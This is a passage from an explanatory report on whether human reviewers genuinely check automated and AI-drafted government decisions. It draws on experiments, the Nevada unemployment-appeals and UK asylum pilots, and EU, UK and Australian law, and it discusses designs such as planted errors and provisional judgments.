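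Explanations can also make people override an AI more often without making their decisions more accurate. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which participants read biographies and decided whether to override an AI's guess that someone was a teacher or a professor. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" instead of words about the job. The participants suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

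In an experiment reported by the health technology site DHInsights, written explanations from a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, but they made doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. A doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague or order another test. This benefit would not show up in many experiments, because participants must decide on the spot.

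### Why the results differ

Results can depend on whether people form a view before they see the advice. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) cites work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that people and AI did worse together when the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. An official who sees the software's answer first may look for evidence to support it, as a doctor might after seeing a predicted discharge date. Officials who have already reached a view will notice when the software's answer differs from their own.

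Staff take longer when they decide before seeing the tool's advice. Time pressure and complex tasks may both increase overreliance on that advice, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. Offices are also least likely to let staff work out their own answer first under these conditions.

Expertise does not consistently protect reviewers from errors when they use automated advice. In the mammogram experiment that the EDPS describes, even experienced radiologists did worse when the AI was wrong, though less experienced ones were more likely to follow it. Experienced pilots have sometimes been more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones. Experience may help people recognise a wrong answer, but after years with a reliable system they may stop looking for what it has missed.

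Incentives affect whether people want to know how a tool works. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as lenders with an AI that predicted who would default. They were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation if an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations covered only financial factors, which suggests that participants didn't want to learn that a profitable choice was discriminatory.

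The biggest difference between these experiments and an office may be how hard it is to disagree with the AI. The professionals in Italy and Germany ticked one box to agree and another to disagree, and no supervisor asked them why. Their independence is therefore poor evidence about offices where disagreeing takes more work than agreeing.

### Quotas, careers and habit

A short experiment can show how people react when time suddenly runs short, but not how they work after months under a quota. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, for example, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues changed the time limits towards the end of a simulated mission in which people matched missiles to targets. An official who has had 60 cases a day since last year, by contrast, has had time to learn which checks a supervisor notices and which can be skipped without anyone noticing.

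Twelve decisions are also too few to form a habit. An official who handles 60 cases in a 390-minute day gets through 12 in less than an hour and a half. In laboratory work on how reliance develops over time, an aid's failures affected people more than its successes did. But that applies only if people discover the failures, and an official who wrongly refuses a claim may never learn of the mistake.

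Experiments also tend to need more errors than a good tool makes. If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases and each participant sees 12, about 89% of participants will see no errors. Even with 1,411 participants, researchers would have only about 170 errors to study. They can make the advice wrong more often, but participants may then become suspicious, whereas an official who has seen hundreds of correct outputs in a row has less reason to be.

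Participants also have much less at stake than people who review automated advice at work. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment earned an average of about €4 to €6, and none risked a promotion by overriding the AI. Follow-up interviews suggest this difference matters, since the 13 professionals who took part saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

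## Generative AI drafts of benefit, asylum and appeal decisions

A risk score gives an official a number to consider alongside the case file. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can summarise the file and draft the decision. Both tasks involve selecting facts, and an official who reads only the draft can't see what the model left out.

Suppose a supermarket cashier resigns after her manager moves her to night shifts. At her unemployment hearing, she explains that nobody else can look after her son at night and submits text messages in which she twice asked to return to day shifts. The model drafts a refusal on the grounds that she "left voluntarily after a disagreement about her schedule", and it cites the correct law. Nothing in the draft is false, but it omits her attempts to keep her job, which might entitle her to benefits. The official would have to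 open the messages to learn about them.

AI drafting can also remove a check that agencies may not have recognised. Officials who are given only a score must write the reasons themselves, and in doing so they may discover that the evidence doesn't support the outcome they had in mind. If the tool also writes the reasons, officials can approve them without having to work them out.

### From the hearing to the signature

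In Nevada, a referee hears unemployment appeals by video. Under the state's plan, a language model drafts the referee's decision from the transcript and documents. Mistakes can occur at each stage, and some are much easier to spot in the draft than others.

| Stage | Possible mistake | Can someone who reads only the draft find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the hearing | A wrong date or a missing "not" | Only if it conflicts with something else in the draft |
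| Finding the relevant law | A law that doesn't apply | Yes, by looking it up |
| Selecting facts | An important document left out | No |
| Writing the reasons | Reasons that don't support the outcome | Yes, by reading carefully |
| Signing | Approval without opening the file | No, because the signature looks the same |

Nevada's unemployment appeals referees have one advantage over many other reviewers of AI drafts. Carl Stanfield, the state employment agency's chief information officer, points out in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that referees took part in the hearing and so know what to look for. A referee who heard a cashier talk about her son that morning would probably notice if the draft left him out.

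A referee who reads the draft three weeks and many hearings later is less able to check it from memory. Some pilots "remembered" evidence that had never appeared in their simulator, and a fluent draft could also shape what a referee recalls. Nevada says two state workers will be involved in each case, but a second worker who missed the hearing would have to rely on the file.

### Nevada's contract and its time savings

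When Christopher Sewell took over Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) in 2023, more than 40,000 appeals were waiting. DETR started working with Google that September, and a state board approved a contract in August 2024. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) puts the contract's cost at roughly $1.38 million. By March 2026, the project's total price had reached $2.6 million and DETR had spent about $1.1 million of it, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

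The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals and gives the results to the model. The model then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim and writes a decision. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, a referee was meant to sign the decision if they agreed with it, or revise it if they didn't, in which case DETR would investigate the discrepancy. These investigations could help DETR find faults in the tool, but referees may also prefer to avoid them by agreeing with the draft.

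Officials expected the tool to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. In 2025 Stanfield said the AI took two minutes to produce a decision and the referee took another three to five to check it. A DETR spokesperson later said the human review took 10 to 30 minutes. If a decision would take three hours to write by hand, even a 30-minute review saves two and a half hours. But Stanfield also said a very simple decision takes 15 minutes to write, so reviewing a draft would save the referee five minutes at best and could take 15 minutes longer than writing the decision by hand.

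AI drafts save the most time in long cases, which are also the hardest to check. A hearing can last five hours. At 150 spoken words a minute, its transcript would have 45,000 words and take three hours to read at 250 words a minute. A referee could read less than 3% of it in five minutes and about 17% in half an hour, and would rely on the draft and their own memory for the rest.

A referee using the tool could read the whole record and still save the time it takes to look up the law and type the decision, but that would be much less time than DETR advertised. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, overstated the problem when she told Gizmodo that the tool saves time only if the review is "very cursory". Stanfield expects referees to research the law less intensively and calls the AI "somewhat of a training tool". New referees who learn the law from its drafts may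 find it harder to recognise when a draft applies the wrong law.

### How accurate Nevada's drafts have to be

Under the contract, the tool's decisions had to be correct 90% of the time, as judged by state workers, though DETR wanted a somewhat higher rate. At 90%, the tool would get 100 of every 1,000 appeals wrong. If referees caught 43% of those errors, as Allegheny County's staff did with mistaken flags, 57 people would still get the wrong decision. This shows how much depends on the referees, but it isn't a forecast, because the two tasks are very different. The published accounts don't give the error rate of referees working alone, which could be higher or lower than 57 in 1,000.

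In DETR's tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to use all the documents. Sewell said DETR had fixed both problems. The missing documents are more worrying, because a referee can look up a law that the draft cites but has no reason to look for a document it doesn't mention. Searching a legal database doesn't prevent mistakes. Gizmodo cites a study by Yale and Stanford researchers in which legal research tools that search such databases gave incorrect or misleading answers to 17–33% of questions. Those products date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

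A factual mistake could be hard to undo. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, explained that a district court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If the referee signs a finding that the cashier simply disliked her schedule, a court may have to accept it. The referee's signature would give the model's selection of facts legal weight it didn't have as a draft.

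### Whether Nevada is using the tool

Accounts from 2025 described the project as a success. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation claimed in an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), that the tool had cut the time for decisions by up to 75% and made them significantly more consistent, but didn't explain how it had measured either. CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025) reported 99.99% accuracy and the state chief information officer's claim of a 30-fold increase in speed. A three-hour decision would take 45 minutes after a 75% cut, but six minutes after a 30-fold increase in speed.

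In March 2026, however, The Nevada Independent reported that DETR was still testing the tool and planned to start using it within weeks. Disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch, and Sewell said that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought". This makes the 2025 figures hard to accept as results from routine use. An accuracy of 99.99% would mean one mistake in 10,000 decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a long struggle to get comfortably past 90%. In *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion column in The Nevada Independent, Bryan Driscoll wrote that DETR had rolled out the tool, but he gave no results from live appeals.

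The shrinking backlog is also poor evidence for the tool. Stanfield said in 2025 that DETR had "pretty much caught up". But soon after the contract was approved, and before the tool's planned launch, Sewell had told Gizmodo that the backlog was already below 5,000. DETR had therefore cleared more than 85% of it without the tool.

Several lawmakers remain doubtful. State senator Dina Neal objects that DETR doesn't need people's consent to put their appeals through the system, and she plans to reintroduce a bill on AI oversight in 2027. Her colleague Skip Daly expects reliance to grow gradually: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Daly is predicting automation creep rather than reporting it, since referees had not yet had time to get used to the system.

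Utah's unemployment agency uses a language model, Google's Gemini, at an earlier stage. Its chatbot questions claimants, then writes case summaries and timelines for the staff who decide claims. *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), the announcement by the supplier, Novatio Solutions, includes no data on accuracy. A Utah official hoped that the chatbot would reduce follow-up calls to claimants about why they had left their jobs. Staff may not need those calls if the chatbot asks good questions, but otherwise the agency will have lost a conversation in which someone might have corrected the summary.

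### The Home Office's asylum trials

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has published better evidence, though its tools don't draft the decision itself. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two of them. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to more than 50 pages. The other finds and summarises official information about conditions in the applicant's country.

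| | Interview summaries | Country information search |
|---|---|---|
| Trial dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the review time, which implies that staff took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without the tool and 49 with it. Staff confirmed in interviews that the summaries saved time. But the exact figures are uncertain, because staff recorded the data themselves and the Home Office picked offices that were available rather than a representative sample.

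Technical specialists checked every interview summary before staff saw it and found 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office withdrew those from the trial. Critics have focused on this figure, and Tim Squirrell of the campaign group Foxglove, quoted in Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, called for a halt to the rollout because of it. The withdrawal matters at least as much, because it prevented the trial from testing whether asylum staff would notice a faulty summary. If the Home Office used the tool without the specialists, and the fault rate stayed the same, staff would receive about 90 faulty summaries in every 1,000. Keeping the specialists would reduce the time saved, since the 23 minutes counts only the time of the staff who decide claims.

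The summaries also didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers left references out to keep the pilot simple. Some staff said they saved very little time as a result, presumably because they went back to the transcript to check. If so, the most careful staff saved the least time. Only 26 of the 60 staff in the first phase answered the survey, and about six of those 26 (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

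### Whether the summaries changed asylum decisions

The Home Office checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion passed its quality review with and without the tool. The evaluation doesn't give the size of this sample, and even a review of every logged case could have missed a serious problem. If 5% of decisions were wrong without the summaries and 8% with them, the trial would have included about 5 wrong decisions out of 95 and 27 out of 334, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Across 50,000 decisions, the same increase would mean 1,500 more people wrongly granted or refused asylum.

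The evaluators interviewed staff to find out whether they relied too heavily on the summaries. None felt that a summary had influenced their decision. As in Allegheny, staff may have underestimated the tool's influence.

Asylum interviews are especially hard to summarise safely because a decision can depend on whether the applicant's account is consistent. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns of misinterpretation when applicants' first language isn't English. For example, a man might say through an interpreter that soldiers came "after the harvest", and later that it was "maybe October". A summary that gives the date as October makes him sound certain. If he wrote "September" on a form, an official who reads only the summary may see a contradiction, even though the transcript shows he was unsure of the date.

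Ministers stress that staff can't use the summary tool to decide a claim, which is true in the sense that it doesn't recommend an outcome. But a legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration law network, points out that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and don't merely organise the original documents. An official who relies on that text makes their own decision, but bases it on facts the model selected.

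The tools' status in 2026 is not entirely clear. *Saving time, risking lives* (Alsherif, 2026) said in January that staff were already using the country search and that the Home Office would introduce the summaries that month. In March, the minister Alex Norris still described both as pilots, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). Applicants aren't told when staff use the tools in their cases, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*. The man in the example therefore wouldn't know to ask whether the official had read his actual words.

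### Where child welfare workers want help

Research in child welfare gives some idea of which parts of this work a language model can do. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used language models to search caseworkers' notes for progress towards the goals in each family's plan, and compared one model's results with labels assigned by people.

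The models could help caseworkers notice gaps, such as a goal that nobody seemed to be working on, but they failed to detect changes in a case that call for social work judgment, where practitioners would most want support. Deciding whether children are now safe with their father takes far more judgment than finding a note that he attended an anger management course. The study didn't test drafting, but a draft decision usually requires both finding facts and judging them, and it presents both in the same confident prose. A model might reliably find the cashier's text messages but judge poorly whether her childcare problem was a good reason to resign.

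### The Chancellor Trap

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, uses an analogy with imperial China to argue that whoever prepares a decision can end up making it. Emperors had the final say, but their territory was too large for them to read every report, so power passed to the people who controlled what reached them and how it was drafted. Tang emperors began using court eunuchs to carry urgent military orders because the regular bureaucracy was slow. Over time, these messengers gained the authority to put some reports first and delay others, which influenced what the emperor treated as urgent.

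In another of Niu's examples, the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. Niu uses the story to show that people stop correcting errors when the consequences for them are too serious. In a modern office, the consequence might be a reputation for being obstructive.

Niu reasons that if approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it, officials will rationally come to depend on the draft. This is the most useful part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on Chinese history. The workload model uses the same reasoning. The historical analogy is weaker in other respects. Zhao Gao punished people because he wanted power, whereas a drafting tool has no such ambition. And unlike an emperor who never saw the distant provinces, a Nevada referee has spoken to the claimant.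 The comparison fits better where the person who signs did not attend the hearing or interview.

Niu also finds that, between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu attributes this to capable governments dealing with failures internally, where the public can't see them. But such governments may also have fewer failures, and the data don't cover drafting. So far the trap is a plausible prediction about AI drafts, and there is no direct evidence that officials have fallen into it.

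### What the pilots leave out

To test that prediction, an agency would need to know how often the signed decisions are right. The Home Office's quality review came closest to measuring this. Nevada's 90% target applies to the tool's output before the referee makes changes, which could improve or worsen it. A better test would be to randomly assign appeals to referees with and without drafts, then have other referees decide a sample from each group using the full record.

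Neither Nevada's published claims nor the Home Office evaluation reports how often later appeals reversed decisions made with the tools. Reversals take months to appear, so short pilots tend to miss them. Reversal rates would also be an incomplete measure of error in Nevada, because a court that defers to the referee on the facts may uphold a decision based on a faulty summary.

The share of drafts that referees edit is quick to measure but can overstate how many errors they correct. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts reach the wrong outcome and referees edit 40, correcting the outcome in 2 and only improving the wording in the other 38. The agency can report that its referees changed 40% of the drafts, although 8 of the 10 wrong outcomes went out. To show how often referees correct errors, it would have to count changes to the outcome, the facts and the law separately from changes of style. It would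 also have to keep the model's first draft, because the signed decision alone doesn't show what the referee changed.

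## Legal tests of a human decision, and measures to keep review real

Laws on automated decisions usually apply only when no person has really taken part, so courts and regulators need a way to tell whether someone has. The EU, the UK and Australia use different tests, so the same refusal can count as a human decision in one jurisdiction and an automated one in another.

### The EU's Article 22 and a credit score

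Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

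The word "solely" allows an organisation to avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company (C-634/21). A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

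The judges wanted to close a gap. If the bank's refusal were the only step that counted as a decision, the woman could have asked the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to tell her.

Under the judgment, reliance on the score matters more than who signed the refusal. But the judgment doesn't define how much reliance is enough, and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions can't by itself prove reliance. It is also less clear how the reasoning applies when the software and the official belong to the same agency, since the claimant already knows whom to ask.

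In February 2025 the court ruled in another credit case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of an automated decision. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a complex description of the algorithm isn't enough. The firm says the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, may eventually clarify the rules on automated decisions, but it doesn't expect them to become as permissive as the UK's. The clarification was still only a possibility in mid-2026.

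### The UK allows automation with safeguards

The UK inherited Article 22 and replaced it on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new rules don't apply to earlier decisions. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* says organisations that automate significant decisions must tell people, let them respond, offer meaningful human intervention and allow them to contest the outcome.

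These safeguards apply only if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The critical question for the ICO is whether a person has the authority, discretion and competence to change the decision and can really influence it before it takes effect, or merely applies the software's result without considering whether it is right. So it treats rejections after a manager's quick glance as automated, even though the manager could have saved any applicant. This is a better test than one based on formal powers alone, though it doesn't explicitly cover whether the reviewer has enough time or is penalised for disagreeing.

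The ICO lets employers either make sure that someone properly considers every candidate, or accept that the software decides and apply the safeguards for automated decisions. An applicant whom the software ranked 90th out of 200 might benefit more from a letter disclosing the ranking, with a right to have someone read the application, than from a manager glancing at it.

The ICO opened a consultation on its guidance in March 2026. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions was due later in the year, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026).

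### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It does not address whether a decision was automated. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include assessing people for public benefits, credit and jobs.

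These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

A developer could comply with Article 14 by providing a clear override button, but an agency could still give each official 60 cases a day. "Support" in Article 26 might include enough time to review each case, but the Act sets no minimum. The Act also generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging.

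### An Australian letter that wasn't a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax officer entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter stating that a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, could settle his debt by paying about A$839,000, including interest. After he paid, the tax office said he still owed interest because the officer had never considered whether to waive it.

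Two of the three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so it didn't bind the tax office. The third judge, Justice Kerr, dissented because he thought the law had to adapt to agencies that increasingly decide without human thought. The High Court refused permission to appeal.

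When no human thought goes into an outcome, EU law gives the person affected extra rights, but under the Australian case *Pintarich* that person may have no decision to enforce or challenge. Many Australian laws avoid this problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision, so the case matters most where no such law exists.

The table shows how each rule would probably apply to the official who sends a pre-filled benefit refusal without opening the file.

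| Rule | Who decided? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | The software, if the official's role was only a formality | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK, Article 22A | The software, because the official didn't consider the result | Generally lawful with the safeguards |
| Australia, *Pintarich* | The official, who meant to refuse | The usual appeal rights |
| EU, AI Act Article 14 | The rule doesn't settle this | Design duties, if the software counts as high-risk AI |

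*Pintarich* sets the lowest bar, since a mental process can be as slight as intending to press the button.

### Australia's unfinished rules

*No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that Kate Chaney, an independent MP, told Parliament the government had accepted the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations for a legal framework and a monitoring body but had implemented neither. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. A public consultation had ended 18 months earlier.

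The existing rules leave gaps, as Chaney (2026) explains in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions is voluntary. A government policy from December 2025 is mandatory but covers only AI, whereas most automated tools, including those used in Robodebt and the aged care assessments, follow fixed rules.

Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require transparency about where agencies automate decisions, human oversight with a power to override in high-risk cases, and a right to fast review. It would also generally prohibit agencies from automating discretionary judgments and let the Ombudsman audit their systems, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).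 The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in November.

A narrower bill would let aged care assessors override the algorithm that sets home care funding, and would require the tool to "support, not replace" their professional judgment. The Senate passed it with votes from the opposition, the Greens and an independent, but iTnews reported in July that the lower house had not passed it. In late November a Senate committee was still calling for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides, according to Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*. Chaney objects that the government's own fix covers only "clearly incorrect" results.

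Disability support has moved in the opposite direction. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The bill, which the government introduced that May, allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations". Its explanatory memorandum defined these to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment and forming a state of mind. Legislation of this kind treats a computer as having carried out the mental process that the judges in *Pintarich* couldn't find.

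*Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026), a highly critical article, reports that the bill became law on 20 August 2026. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, had warned that it would let the minister automate decisions that ordinarily rely on human judgment, and that automated decisions would be harder to review. According to Chaney, one reason review would be harder is that even the tribunal that hears appeals could only tell the agency to reassess the person and put the new answers through the tool.

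None of the Senate's changes to the bill concerned automation, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), but some addressed problems familiar from Robodebt. If the agency thinks a participant owes a debt, it must tell them why, give them 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money. Another change treats a request for reassessment as refused if the agency hasn't decided on it within 90 days. The person can then seek a review, but a staff shortage can lead to the refusal of requests that nobody has considered.

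On 5 November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, warned in its report *Computer Says No* that the government risked repeating Robodebt. The report made eight recommendations, including mandatory audits, a public list of systems and an independent body with powers to investigate, according to the Vietnamese news outlet Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. The government still hadn't said when it would publish its draft framework. Tin Tức also reports that the aged care tool often underestimates people's needs, a claim the Ombudsman's investigation didn't test.

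### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Most of these proposals would give a person more power over the tool. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this can make things worse. He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and found that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies then legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person in charge, who takes the blame instead of the agency and its supplier.

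In a 2016 Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis objected that a judge had sentenced him with the help of a risk score whose workings were secret. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores as long as the score didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The court permitted the score partly because the judge was free to ignore it, although Loomis still couldn't examine how it worked.

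Green proposes that an agency should first have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the plan and approve or reject it. Reviewers need the power to change how an algorithm is used. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group couldn't change how the algorithm was applied.

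His argument that oversight can legitimise a bad tool is convincing, and it holds even when reviewers catch some errors. A reviewer who catches a third of them could still reassure a minister enough to keep a tool that should be withdrawn. But his claim about people's abilities is too general. Allegheny's hotline staff often reached the right result when a fault gave them wrong scores, and the Colorado teams that saw a score did better than those that didn't. In both places, staff had information from outside the tool and time to discuss it.

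Those results are the best argument for human review. A person can notice a problem the designers never considered and act before anyone loses money. Chaney's survey of 761 people in her constituency also suggests the public wants it, with nearly 85% supporting human oversight of all automated decisions. The respondents may not represent Australians in general, and their support doesn't show that oversight works. If anything, it helps explain why agencies find it so useful to promise a human reviewer.

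### The case for open automation

If reviewers add almost nothing, an agency could let the software issue the decisions, disclose this, and move its staff to appeals. This might help in the workload model's example, where an officer receives 60 outputs a day, 6 of them wrong, and has time to check only 2. If the software issued all 60 decisions, the officer could instead hear 9 appeals a day at 40 minutes each. The table assumes that the officer decides every check and appeal correctly and that no more than 9 people appeal each day.

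| Arrangement | Errors corrected per week, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Two checks a day, chosen at random | 1 |
| Two checks a day, 30% of them on wrong outputs | 3 |
| Appeals, if 5% of wrongly decided people appeal | 1.5 |
| Appeals, if 10% appeal | 3 |
| Appeals, if half appeal | 15 |

Open automation corrects more errors than well-targeted checks if more than 10% of the people with wrong decisions appeal. Fewer may do so. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and Michigan later reversed about 44,000 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. An appeal also comes after the decision, so the agency would have to keep paying people until it had heard their appeals to leave them no worse off while they wait.

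The appeal must also be able to change the result. If the person hearing it can only rerun the same formula, as Chaney says of the disability scheme, the agency has automated the appeal too. Appeals need to correct the rule as well as the individual case, which the Robodebt appeals didn't do.

Open automation is better suited to decisions that depend on a simple fact, such as a child's birthday or a traffic speed, than to those that require judgment, such as whether cancelling someone's payment is appropriate. Chaney accepts that automating routine decisions can free staff for complex ones. The EDPS suggests a similar division, in which welfare software would alert an official when records conflict. But it warns that systems often can't detect when a case is beyond their capabilities. For example, software without access to a claimant's dismissal letter won't detect that the letter conflicts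 with last year's salary.

The comparison also changes if staff have a reasonable workload. An officer with 9 cases a day can check them all and correct errors before they take effect, which appeals can't do. The case for open automation is therefore strongest where human review has already become a formality.

### Judging the case before seeing the output

Agencies that keep human review can try to make it more independent by having officials reach a view before the software shows its answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to choose healthier ingredients for meals, and tested designs that made them either decide before seeing the software's advice, wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though people disliked the designs that worked best.

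Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from AI. Those who recorded a provisional opinion first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. If an agency's tool is very accurate, requiring a provisional opinion first might cause more errors than it prevents.

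The officer with 60 cases a day would have time to decide only about two of them before seeing the tool's output. If those two were chosen at random, an agency with 50 such officers would collect 1,000 independent decisions in ten working days. If a second official settled the disagreements with the tool, the agency could estimate a 10% error rate to within about 2 percentage points.

### Planting errors

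Airports already test screeners with software that projects images of guns or knives into X-rays of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. A benefit agency could follow the Global Privacy Assembly's suggestion and test its reviewers with planted errors, using either invented claims or real claims with altered outputs. It would need to stop any incorrect letters resulting from the test before they went out.

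A small test gives an agency only a rough estimate of how often its staff catch errors. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the rate in the test is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53–67%. An agency should therefore combine results across an office before drawing conclusions about its reviewers, and should not discipline one person on the basis of a few cases. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because staff who spot an income of €9 million may still miss a salary that is a year out of date.

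Planted errors might improve attention too. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants missed 7% of target objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If a tool is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, adding 20 planted errors would make errors about three times as common. This could plausibly keep officials alert, but weighing a claimant's evidence is very different from searching a picture.

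### Minimum times and equal effort

A minimum review time has weaker support. A timer can stop an official from approving 50 cases in ten seconds, but the official can leave the file open and answer email. The minimum helps mainly if the agency lowers its targets to match. A minimum of 15 minutes would limit a 390-minute day to 26 cases, and the official could then fully check 7 of them instead of 2 out of 60. A cap on daily cases would do the same without making officials wait out a timer.

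The evidence that effort matters is better. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found that people were considerably more likely to end up with an option if it was the default, though most of the choices had nothing to do with benefits. In the American studies of risk scores, the tool's influence also lasted longer where disagreeing required a written reason, although the agencies differed in other ways.

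It would be better to equalise the effort by making rejection easier than by making acceptance harder. If officials had to spend an extra minute explaining each acceptance, the officer with 60 cases would have no time left for either check. Rejection could be made easier by, for example, no longer requiring a supervisor's permission and replacing the long report with a short note. A supervisor could then review a random sample of acceptances and rejections, which would still deter favouritism and also catch officials who wrongly follow the tool.

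### Publishing how many errors staff catch

Publishing error-catching rates would make it harder for an agency to claim effective oversight without evidence, which is Green's main concern. But there is little direct evidence that publication improves decisions, and a single published figure would be easy to manipulate. Suppose a tool gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. Staff catch 40 of the errors, or 80%, but also overturn 5% of the 950 correct outputs, or about 48. With the 10 errors they missed, that leaves about 58 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if they had accepted every output.

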